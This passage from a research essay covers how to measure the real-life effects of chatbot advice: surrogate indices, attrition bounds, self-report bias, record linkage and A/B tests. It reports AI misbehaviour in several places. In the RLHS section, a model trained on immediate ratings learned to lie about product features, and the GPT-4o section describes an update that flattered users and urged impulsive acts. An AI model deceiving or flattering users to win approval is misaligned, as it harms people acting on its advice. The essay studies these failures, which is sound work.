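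Without these assumptions, the early data are of little use. If Prentice's criterion might not hold, the six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Sigerson and colleagues describe a less encouraging case, a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where methods that estimated long-term effects from nonexperimental data were often biased and sometimes got the direction wrong. They also warn that an index can have a narrow margin of error that doesn't account for this kind of mistake.

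Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have correctly predicted the results of many trials. This is realistic for job training, where governments have run trials for decades, but it will be harder for marriage advice. To learn which early signs predict that a marriage will last 20 years, researchers need couples who married at least 20 years ago, and the signs that mattered for them may matter less now.

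### Which early signs suit advice?

The quickest measure is whether people intend to act, since a chatbot can ask at the end of the conversation. But people often don't do what they intend to, as Levitt's volunteers showed. The bigger problem is that intention measures how persuasive the advice was, so a chatbot that talked people into bad investments would score well.

Thumbs-up ratings and mood after the conversation have a similar weakness, and an improvement in mood may fade within weeks. Mood makes sense as a surrogate only if the advice was meant to help someone through a bad evening.

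Reported follow-through is closer to the outcome, but it is useful only when researchers already know that the action helps. If good trials have shown that joining an employer's pension plan leaves people better off, it is reasonable to count how many people say they joined. There is no such evidence for leaving a job or a husband, so a high rate of follow-through could mean that the advice helped people or that it harmed them.

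Early milestones are usually a better choice, particularly when the milestone is the outcome itself, measured sooner. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found this simple approach hard to beat. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. But early results are sometimes the opposite of later ones. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. When it turned off filters against clickbait and other poor content for some users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years.

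Much good advice probably resembles these exceptions. Retraining as a nurse lowers a person's income before raising it, and couples may argue more in the first weeks of talking about their problems. Two months is also short compared with a career. Some outcomes, such as divorce, are all-or-nothing and have no early version. For the man with the bad manager, researchers could record at six months whether he has a job, what it pays and whether he wants to stay in it, and use older records to weight the answers.

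Where no older records exist, researchers can ask experts to forecast the outcomes. Experts can consider things that no dataset covers, such as a new kind of pension, but they can also be badly wrong, as therapists often are about which patients will get worse. A sensible design would give forecasters each participant's situation after six months and ask for the probability that the participant will be content at work in five years, without revealing who got the advice. This prevents forecasters from rewarding advice they agree with, but it also forces them to assume Prentice's criterion, because they cannot allow for any effect of the advice that has not shown up by six months.

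### Showing raters simulated consequences

Companies also use surrogates to train chatbots, which can make the surrogates less reliable, because training pushes a model toward whatever raises the score. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that notices that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts later activity as well as it did.

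Chatbots usually learn from people who rate answers as soon as they read them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these raters are guessing how the advice will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence the guess by sounding optimistic. They propose hindsight simulation instead. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, then a second AI model simulates what happens next. The rater scores the conversation only after that.

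The main tests used shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as televisions, while the user could see only some information and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. If the product met the requirement, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. Another AI model took the place of the human raters.

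One small model trained on immediate ratings got a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' actual results averaged −0.71 because it had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The version trained with hindsight simulation got a satisfaction score of 0.41, but its users' results averaged 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Participants rated the conversation both before and after learning whether anything they bought met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

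| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is good evidence against using satisfaction at the end of a conversation as a surrogate, because that satisfaction could not distinguish a chatbot that helped people from one that misled them.

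Hindsight simulation replaces the rater's guess about the outcome with a simulator's. Liang and colleagues argue that this is an improvement even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's answer does not influence the simulator, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it will be. As evidence, they report that users' average result fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when they used a much weaker simulator.

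However, this simulator had an easy job, because anyone can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. To predict whether a man will be happier in a new job, it would have to rely on what it had learned from its training text, which may be little more than conventional wisdom. If it wrongly predicted that people who leave their jobs nearly always thrive, raters would keep seeing good outcomes and the chatbot would learn to recommend leaving. Users would suffer from the simulator's mistake even though the chatbot had not deceived anybody. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would all reflect the same mistake.

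Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Before anyone relies on a simulator for life advice, researchers could test whether it predicts the results of real trials. A good one should predict that the Dutch emails would raise employment and that Bob Emploi would not. The trials would have to be unpublished, though, because published results might be in the simulator's training data.

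### When the model or its users change

A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Suppose a company has shown that savings after six months predict how its chatbot's users fare later, and then releases a new model that recommends riskier investments. People might save as much as before and retire with much less. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates generally work only for experiments of the same kind, and that they go out of date as the product changes. The company should therefore recheck its surrogate whenever it changes the model substantially, gives advice on a new subject or starts using the surrogate as a training target.

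Researchers can test an index of early signs long before participants retire. They can use six-month data to predict where participants will be after one year, compare the prediction with what happens, and repeat this at two years and five. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) made this kind of check on a surrogate index for revenue. With anything more than the first month of data, the index gave estimates that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue after 18 months. If the index for a chatbot's advice is already wrong at one year, researchers should not trust it to predict outcomes at 30 years.

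They can also test Prentice's criterion by checking whether advised and unadvised people with the same surrogate fare equally well. This can take far fewer people than measuring the effect of the advice. In the confidence example, a trial would need about 9,700 people per group to detect the fall in success from 55% to 53%. Among confident people, the fall is from 70% to 54%, which a trial could detect with about 300 people per group. A fairly small study could therefore show the company that confidence was no longer a useful surrogate, though it could not show that the advice was harmful.

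A surrogate can also become unreliable when new kinds of users arrive. If a career chatbot for recent graduates becomes popular with people who have been out of work for years, the same number of interviews may lead to fewer jobs, so researchers would need to re-estimate the link for the new group. Evidence against a surrogate or a treatment may not apply to other groups either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart problems.

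Companies tend to stop experiments when early results look bad, so they have much less evidence about whether surrogates work for harmful changes than for helpful ones. They could reduce this gap by continuing to follow people after withdrawing the advice. Companies also often update the product during long experiments. After five years of access to a chatbot, participants might have used a dozen different models, and researchers could not tell which had helped. Researchers could instead give people advice from a single model for a few weeks and then follow them for years.

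## Keeping track of people: dropout, self-reports and official records

Random assignment gives researchers two comparable groups at the start of a trial. Months or years later, they have to find everyone again and learn how each person is doing. Some people will have moved or lost interest, and those who answer may misremember or not be fully truthful. Either problem can bias the comparison if it affects one group more than the other.

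### When people stop answering

Long studies can lose many of their participants, a problem called attrition. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. About a year later, only 37% of them answered a second survey.

Attrition biases a trial when the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. If people who quit their jobs on a chatbot's advice and regret it are too embarrassed to reply, the advised group's average will leave out its failures. Equal response rates don't rule this out, because the control group might lose just as many people for a different reason, such as being busy with new jobs.

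Whether the treated group or the control group loses more people depends on the trial. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, controls who know they are controls tend to drop out more often than treated participants. But *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* found that about 22% of people assigned to chatbots dropped out, a higher rate than among controls. Using a chatbot for weeks takes effort, while controls may only have to fill in surveys. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial of 285 people, more people left the chatbot group, and those who dropped out had been more depressed and anxious at the start than those who stayed. The remaining chatbot users could therefore look healthier than the controls even if the chatbot did nothing.

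### Putting limits on the damage

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to advice and 1,000 to no advice. A year later, 900 advised people answer the survey and 540 of them report a good outcome, such as a job they like. Among the unadvised, 800 answer and 464 report a good outcome. The advice seems to have raised the success rate from 58% to 60%, but the outcomes of the 300 people who didn't answer are unknown.

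The most cautious approach is to calculate worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the missing people. For the lower bound, we count all 100 missing advised people as failures and all 200 missing unadvised people as successes. For the upper bound, we do the opposite.

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds, which assume that advice doesn't make some people more likely to answer and others less likely. In this example, anyone who would answer without the advice must also answer with it. The advised respondents then include about 800 who would have answered either way and about 100 who answered only because they got the advice. Nobody can tell who those 100 are, so Lee's method removes 100 successes to get the lower bound and 100 failures to get the upper one.

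| | Success, advised | Success, unadvised | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 540 of 900 (60%) | 464 of 800 (58%) | +2 points |
| Lee's lower bound | 440 of 800 (55%) | 464 of 800 (58%) | −3 points |
| Lee's upper bound | 540 of 800 (67.5%) | 464 of 800 (58%) | +9.5 points |
| Worst-case lower bound | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 664 of 1,000 (66.4%) | −12.4 points |
| Worst-case upper bound | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 464 of 1,000 (46.4%) | +17.6 points |

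Neither method can show whether this advice helped. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the worst-case bounds equals the sum of the two groups' missing shares, here 10% plus 20%, so these bounds are rarely informative when many people leave. Lee's bounds are less than half as wide, but they cover only people who would respond whichever group they were in, as Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes*. Neither set of bounds accounts for chance error.

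Lee's assumption could easily fail for advice. A helpful chatbot might make most users more willing to answer, while a few whom it seriously harmed refuse further contact. If the advice persuaded 150 people to answer and drove 50 away, the response rates would be the same as before, but only 750 people in each group would answer with or without the advice. The bounds would then run from −9.9 to +16.8 points.

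Some estimated effects stay positive across the full range of Lee's bounds. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* reports a Ugandan trial of a course that taught children to judge claims about medical treatments. A year later, children in the schools that taught the course scored 16.7 percentage points higher on a test, and Lee's bounds ran from 6.4 to 26.6. On one task in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the estimated effect on scores was +0.77, but the bounds included zero, running from −1.58 to +1.90, and the researchers doubted that Lee's assumption held.

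Researchers who want a single estimate can give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who left. This works only if the measured characteristics account for who left. Ghanem and colleagues instead correct for dropout using people's outcomes from before the trial. Their method assumes that earlier outcomes relate to later ones in the same way for people who leave and people who stay. When they applied it to a trial of the Mexican cash-transfer program Progresa, the estimate differed significantly from both the uncorrected and the weighted estimates.

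It is better to lose fewer people in the first place, and paying them helps. *Designing and using incentives to support recruitment and retention in clinical trials* cites a review in which money raised response to postal questionnaires by 18% and to electronic ones by 25%, while other gifts made no difference. If 60% of people would answer an electronic questionnaire without payment, payment would raise that to about 75%. The evidence for reminders, the most popular method, is weak, according to *How do trial teams plan for retention during the design stage*.

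Payments should be the same for both groups. Unequal bonuses may explain the uneven dropout in the trial that paid people to give up AI.

### What people say about themselves

Researchers can only learn whether someone likes a new job by asking them. If both groups exaggerate equally, the comparison isn't distorted, but advice can change how people answer as well as how they live.

People may want to please the researchers, especially after weeks with a friendly chatbot. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review that found that participants who knew their treatment reported effects 0.56 standard deviations larger than those who didn't. Some of that difference may be a real benefit of expecting to improve, but it is more than ten times the effect of 0.05 standard deviations that researchers might be trying to detect in a trial of good advice. Researchers should also be careful with reports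 of following advice, because people in the UK AI Security Institute's trial who had only chatted about hobbies reported following advice too.

Even people who try to answer honestly can misremember. A budgeting chatbot that taught people to track their spending might lead them to report more of it, and so appear to have made them spend more. People also have reasons to defend their choices. A man who gave up a secure job may tell himself and the researchers that he was right to leave. Friends or relatives, like those Levitt surveyed, might give more reliable accounts.

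Advice can also change the scale on which people judge themselves. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes someone who rated a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone and rated the same pain at 5. Psychologists call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study of training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the training as helpful. The researchers suspected the training had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic.

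They suggested asking people after the training to rate how they were before it. Suppose a woman rates her interviewing skills at 7 before using a career chatbot. She improves, but the chatbot also shows her how much she didn't know, so she now rates herself at 6. Looking back, she rates her earlier skills at 4. Measured against her original rating, she has lost one point, but measured against her revised one, she has gained two.

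Retrospective ratings can also be biased, because people who have put in a lot of effort may underrate their former selves to feel that it was worthwhile. In *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*, using retrospective ratings made the program look more effective, which would happen whether people's scales had shifted or they were underrating their former selves. A control group does not solve the problem, since only the advised group's scale may have shifted. For interviewing skills, I would trust a practice interview more than either self-rating.

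### Reducing the errors

With daily diaries, people have less to remember. Zhao and colleagues used eleven short daily surveys to ask participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing and working. But daily questions about socializing might prompt people to socialize.

Researchers also need to check what people report against what they do. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The self-reports may still have been right, because the usage data covered fewer people and only one chatbot.

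Someone who does not know a participant's group can rate the outcomes that call for judgment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials and concluded that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits. An assessor could talk to the man about his work without knowing whether a chatbot had advised him. The man might well mention the chatbot, so a second assessor could grade a transcript with those remarks removed.

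This doesn't reduce the man's own wish to please. Researchers can reduce it by giving both groups a chatbot and not telling them which version is being tested. But this secrecy may lower the response rate. *Interventions to improve recruitment and retention in clinical trials* cites a single trial in which questionnaire response was 37% higher when participants knew which treatment they were getting.

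### Linking people to official records

Tax, employment and hospital records do not depend on participants remembering events or answering a survey. Several of the job-advice trials relied on employment records. Records can also cover more years than surveys. In a trial of Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people, surveys covered four years and earnings records covered nine (Schochet, 2014, *Do Administrative Records and Survey Data Yield Similar Impact Estimates on Earnings?*).

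Researchers should ask participants for consent to link their records before random assignment, so that the advice cannot affect who agrees. *Linking Survey and Twitter Data* reports consent rates from 19% to 96.5% across studies. People seem wary of sharing financial data. In *Exploring attitudes and variation by sociodemographic factors in consent*, only 46% of 662 participants in a birth cohort study agreed to let researchers link theirs. The wording of the consent form must also satisfy the organisations that hold the records. *Accessing routinely collected health data to improve clinical trials* (Macnair, Love and colleagues, 2021) describes a prostate cancer trial that first approached two British agencies in 2014. The last data did not arrive until 2020, partly because the agencies judged the trial's consent form insufficient.

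The researchers then apply to each agency and, once it approves, send a list of participants' identifying details. The agency or a trusted third party finds the matching records, removes the names and returns the rest, often through a secure computer system. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) explains that matching is nearly free of error in Scandinavia because each resident has one number for taxes, health care and education. Elsewhere, agencies often have to compare names, birth dates and addresses.

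One method of linking records accepts a match only if the details satisfy fixed rules, so a misspelled name can make it miss a true match. Another method estimates the odds that two records belong to the same person. For each detail, it compares how often records agree when they belong to the same person (m) with how often they agree when they belong to different people (u). Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u. Two different people have the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex roughly doubles the odds, while agreement on an exact date of birth can multiply them by thousands.

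Mistakes in matching people to official records can shrink the measured effect of advice. If an agency fails to match 10% of people at random and researchers count them as unemployed, a real gain of 5 percentage points in employment will look like 4.5. Advice that leads people to move house or change their names could cause more missed matches in the advised group, which would bias the result.

Getting official records takes time. For *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment*, Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues (2025) sought data on 859 people from eight New Zealand agencies. One refused because it lacked the staff, and the first data from the others took between 96 and 854 days to arrive. The team got records for 96% of these people and questionnaires from 85%, but linkage cost about NZ$20,800 and the questionnaires about NZ$11,700. They estimate that the costs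 would be similar for 5,000 people, because many agency fees are fixed.

British researchers have had worse experiences. Taylor, Pagel and colleagues report in *The Road to Hell Winds On* (2026) that they waited two and a half years for one study's data, later had to apply again to reuse it for another, and expect to have to destroy it eventually. *Models of housing and support to reduce risks of COVID-19 infection* describes a homelessness trial in which every participant consented to data linkage, but after more than two years of delays the linkage never happened.

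Official records can be misleading too. Earnings records can miss cash work, and if a health chatbot persuades people to see a doctor, the number of recorded illnesses will rise without anyone getting sicker. *Do Estimated Impacts on Earnings Depend on the Source of the Data* (Barnow and Greenberg, 2015) examined eight trials of social programs and found that surveys usually showed larger gains in earnings than official records did. People probably overreported overtime in the surveys, but the records left out some income. *Do Administrative and Survey Data Tell the Same Impact Story?* (Harvill, Peck and Walton, 2025) found the opposite in a job-training trial, where records showed a gain in earnings and the survey did not. Neither source is always more reliable, so researchers should use both when they can.

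Privacy is a particular worry with chatbots because a conversation about a failing marriage, for example, may identify someone even without a name. Harron and colleagues say it is virtually impossible to make individual records fully anonymous while keeping them detailed enough for research. But a chatbot company does not need to see its users' tax returns. It could tell an independent team which users were in which group, and that team could look at the returns and send back only the group averages.

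### Farm advice in Odisha

In the Indian state of Odisha, researchers could check farmers' reports against satellite images. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Ama Krushi, a free phone service that the nonprofit Precision Development (PxD) built with the state government. Farmers got weekly recorded messages on topics such as pests, fertilizer and coming storms, and could call a hotline with questions. The researchers gave access to about half of 13,675 rice farmers, chosen at random.

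The researchers planned follow-up surveys for only 5,204 of the farmers. According to PxD's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025), the advised farmers reported harvests 4.1% larger than the control group's, or about 100 kilograms more rice each, and yields per hectare 1.7% higher. In the second season, about a fifth of the control group reported losing more than half their crop, and such losses were 10% less common among advised farmers.

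Farmers who had received two years of free help might have exaggerated their harvests out of politeness, and those with good harvests might have been more willing to answer. Sales receipts would not be enough to check total harvests, because farmers sold only 35% of their rice. The researchers had mapped each farmer's main rice plot at the start, so they could calculate from satellite images how green the plots were. They used this to predict yields for all 13,675 farmers, including those who had never had a follow-up survey or had stopped answering.

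PxD's *Impact Evaluation of Ama Krushi* reports that the satellite measure confirmed the main survey results, so neither dropout nor biased reporting seems to explain them. However, the satellite measure of yields was imprecise because most plots were smaller than a hectare and farmers seem to have changed which part they planted from season to season. This check could expose a large exaggeration but might miss one of a percentage point or two, which matters because the reported gain in yield is 1.7%. PxD was also evaluating its own service, though with university economists.

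In areas where heavy rain had submerged fields in the first year, advised farmers reported harvests 9.4% larger than the control group's. In areas hit by a severe river flood the next year, when advice could probably do little, they reported no benefit. This difference is some reassurance that the farmers weren't exaggerating out of politeness, since they would probably have done so in both places.

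### Letting a language model classify the interviews

Telephone interviews reach people who ignore questionnaires, but someone has to turn each conversation into data. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Fu-LLM, to do this for a Chinese heart trial. They used software-generated transcripts of 1,046 calls, typically about two and a half minutes long. The model classified whether the participant was the one speaking, and whether they had died, been in the hospital, had surgery or taken medication, as yes, no, uncertain or not mentioned.

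Fu-LLM's answers matched those of a panel of experienced interviewers 93.7% of the time. The model matched 97.5% of the panel's yes answers and 95.0% of its no answers. Agreement was lowest on hospital stays, at 82.7%, partly because people spoke vaguely about going for "health examinations". In one call, the speech software wrongly transcribed a word as "dead", and the model recorded a death.

On calls from one hospital, Fu-LLM agreed with the panel 92.3% of the time, while four trainee doctors agreed with the panel 83.4% of the time. The trainees had each done only about 30 such interviews, so this doesn't show that the model is better than experts. General models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 82.5% to 86.1% on the full set of calls, and current ones would probably do better. If staff had reviewed only the calls that Fu-LLM marked yes, they would have had 57% fewer judgments to make and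 missed about one event in 40.

If the model is equally accurate for both groups, its errors reduce the measured effect to the true effect multiplied by (0.975 + 0.950 − 1), or 0.925, so a true difference of 4 percentage points would appear as 3.7. Unequal accuracy is more dangerous because it can create a difference where none exists. If 20% of each group had the event, and the model wrongly recorded one for 5% of the others in one group and 7% in the other, the trial would show a false difference of 1.6 points. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the heart trial's two groups. In a trial of advice, however, people who had spent months with a chatbot might talk differently from the controls, so staff should check a random sample of calls from each group.

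Models also change. GPT-4's agreement with the panel on one hospital's calls went from 87.5% in September 2023 to 83.4% four months later and back up to 87.3% in April 2025. In a long trial, researchers should keep the recordings and classify them all with the same model version at the end.

With automation, researchers running a trial of 20,000 people could ask "How are things at work?" and let participants answer in their own words instead of ticking boxes. A person would need more than 800 hours to listen to that many calls of this length. The model could also work from transcripts with every mention of the chatbot removed, which would make it a blinded assessor.

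Even a model that classifies interviews perfectly is limited to what people said. Shi and colleagues compared the answers about surgery with medical records of a particular heart procedure. Fu-LLM's classifications matched the records only 53.2% of the time, and the expert panel's, based on the same calls, matched 56.4% of the time. The interviewers had asked about "surgery" because they thought participants might not recognize the procedure's name.

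## Testing model versions on the users of a live product

Unlike most researchers, companies that run chatbots already have millions of users, can instantly assign them to groups at random, and can record everything they type. This lets the companies run A/B tests, which are randomized trials that compare two versions of a product on its own users. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the tests are short and usually measure how people use the chatbot rather than how they fare after following its advice.

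### How an A/B test works

To find out whether a new version of its assistant is better than the current one, a company can randomly assign some users to each version for the whole test. It logs how often people open the assistant, how many messages they send, and whether they tap thumbs up, ask for a different answer or leave. It then compares the averages for the two groups.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta tests new versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for fun and company rather than advice. Each version first goes through benchmarks, comparisons by human raters and safety checks. Meta then typically runs it on 10% of traffic for a week, with another 10% as the control group.

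The first of Meta's two main measures is breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the characters. If Ȳᵢ is the share of periods, such as days, in which person i used them, and n is the number of people in the group, then

breadth = (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳₙ) / n.

The other measure is depth, which reflects how much people use the characters if they use them at all. If Sᵢ is person i's total use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, then

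depth = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (number of people with S above zero).

For each measure, Meta calculates the new version's percentage gain, called the lift:

lift = 100 × (new version's value / current version's value − 1).

If people use the current version an average of 2.0 days a week and the new one 2.1, the lift in breadth is 5%.

Depth alone can be misleading because it leaves out people who stopped using the product. In the invented test below, the new version drives away half the casual users and changes nothing else.

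| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Casual users, 10 messages each | 400 | 200 |
| Keen users, 60 messages each | 100 | 100 |
| Total messages | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Depth | 20.0 | 26.7 |

Depth rises by 33% although nobody sends more messages. The version affects who is in the average, so this is selection bias again. Breadth would fall and reveal the problem because it counts everyone assigned.

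A version normally ships if it passes the safety checks and its lift is positive and larger than chance would explain, though managers can decide otherwise. Seven of the eight versions Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 had a positive lift. The fourteenth version raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Testing on real people showed that the twelfth barely changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%, even though a model trained to predict people's preferences had rated its replies to users as better 70.7% of the time.

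But engagement can rise for reasons that have little to do with good advice. For example, letting users ask the characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The characters also became much better at following their creators' instructions, so making them more engaging did not have to make them worse in other ways.

Nie and colleagues also found that thumbs-up ratings were a poor training target. People often gave a thumbs up when the character thanked them or said good night at the end of a conversation, and rarely when it asked a clarifying question. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to flatter people and to give long answers instead of asking questions. If the man with the bad manager wanted advice on whether to quit, the assistant might not ask about his savings.

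### Predicting engagement before the test

Even Meta has more candidate versions than it can test. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before any user saw them, which versions of a Meta assistant would raise engagement. They trained a model to estimate from a conversation whether the user would return within six hours. Each candidate version answered the same 4,832 prompts, and the model scored the answers. A formula then combined the scores with other information, such as whether the candidate belonged to a more or less capable class of model than the version it would replace.

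The researchers fixed the formula and then checked it against 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. It predicted a clear rise or fall in engagement in 75 of them. It was right in 58, and in the other 17 the A/B test found no clear effect. It never got the direction wrong, whereas the scores alone got it wrong 31 times. However, all 31 errors came from comparing different classes of model. When both versions were from the same class, the formula was only slightly better than the scores alone, and Meta mostly uses it to choose between versions of the same class.

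Li and colleagues say that their target "is not user welfare". A user may return within six hours because the assistant solved a problem or because it didn't. They therefore want to use the formula only to choose which versions to test, and to use randomized tests and human review to decide which to release. But the randomized tests also measure engagement, over seven days, so the process takes account of how users fare only if the human reviewers consider it.

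### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had done well in an A/B test, but withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

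The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B test results look good.

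People probably did prefer the new version, so the A/B test may have been accurate about what it measured, but OpenAI acknowledges that it lacked the right signals to detect the problem. A larger test with the same measures would have shown the same preference more precisely. A sycophancy test or more attention to the expert testers would have caught this failure faster than waiting for life outcomes. But a sycophancy test detects only a fault that someone has thought to look for. If an assistant gave bad career advice in a polite and balanced way, an A/B test and a sycophancy test could both miss it.

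OpenAI also wrote that a year earlier it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use had not been a primary focus.

### Approval before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study that found high approval of potentially disempowering conversations, also looked for signs of what happened to users later. Its researchers used AI models to check 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the conversation might give the user false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgments to Claude, and that the user was letting Claude make decisions or take actions that should reflect the user's own values.

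Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But the risks were concentrated where people seek personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of all use. An A/B test that averages over every conversation could therefore miss that a version gives worse relationship advice if it is also better at coding.

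The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had occurred. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

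The researchers studied approval using a separate set of conversations that users had rated. According to Anthropic's summary, approval of the risky conversations fell below average when users seemed to have acted on value judgments or decisions they regretted. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

The drop in approval is less informative than it looks, because the signs of regret came from the same conversations as the ratings, and someone who has just told Claude that its advice was a mistake is unlikely to tap thumbs up. The exception for false beliefs matters more for outcome testing. A woman who regrets a message to her sister knows that something went wrong, but if Claude has wrongly convinced her that her sister is plotting against her, she may be grateful for the warning. She might give the same answer if asked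 again in three months. To detect this kind of harm, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on her opinion of the advice, such as whether she and her sister still speak.

### Four weeks with different chatbot styles

In 2025 Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial that was closer to an outcome test, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned a third to text, a third to a neutral voice and a third to a more expressive voice. Within each third, they randomly assigned people to have personal conversations, impersonal conversations or conversations about anything they liked, which made nine groups.

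The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Across all nine groups, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and socialized less.

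Only some of these results come from random assignment. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare styles but can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier. With about 327 people per style, it had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations, several times larger than the usual effects of advice.

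Still, a company could copy the basic design. The trial randomized features a company controls, such as the chatbot's voice, and participants then answered questions about their lives as well as the product.

### What usage data can add

Companies can also survey their existing users and compare the answers with usage logs. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that among about 2,000 Claude users, well-being tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) says the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, asking them to rate their satisfaction with life, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves. Time spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with well-being, but people who used AI more deliberately were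 doing better. Young adults reported the steepest decline in how capable they felt.

Nobody randomly assigned these people to use Claude deliberately, and people whose lives are in order may find it easier to use any tool that way. The weak link with time spent doesn't show that using Claude is harmless, because people with demanding, satisfying jobs may use it heavily, which could hide a harmful effect. In the trial that paid people to give up AI, Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by about as much among heavy daily users as among lighter ones, but by more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Logs that only count minutes wouldn't show that difference. The decline among young adults could also have many causes, and the study had no control group of young adults without Claude.

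### Turning a product test into an outcome test

A company could use the same system to find out how people fare after getting advice. When someone first asks for advice, the assistant could invite them to join a study. If they agree, software could randomly choose which version answers. If the invitation came after the advice, a flattering version might recruit more people and happier people, which would bias the comparison.

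Weeks and months later, the company would email participants, including those who no longer used the product, and ask about the outcomes it had registered in advance. With permission, it could link their answers to logs or official records. Anthropic (2026) has already linked answers from its Economic Index Survey to data on how people use Claude, through a system designed to protect their privacy.

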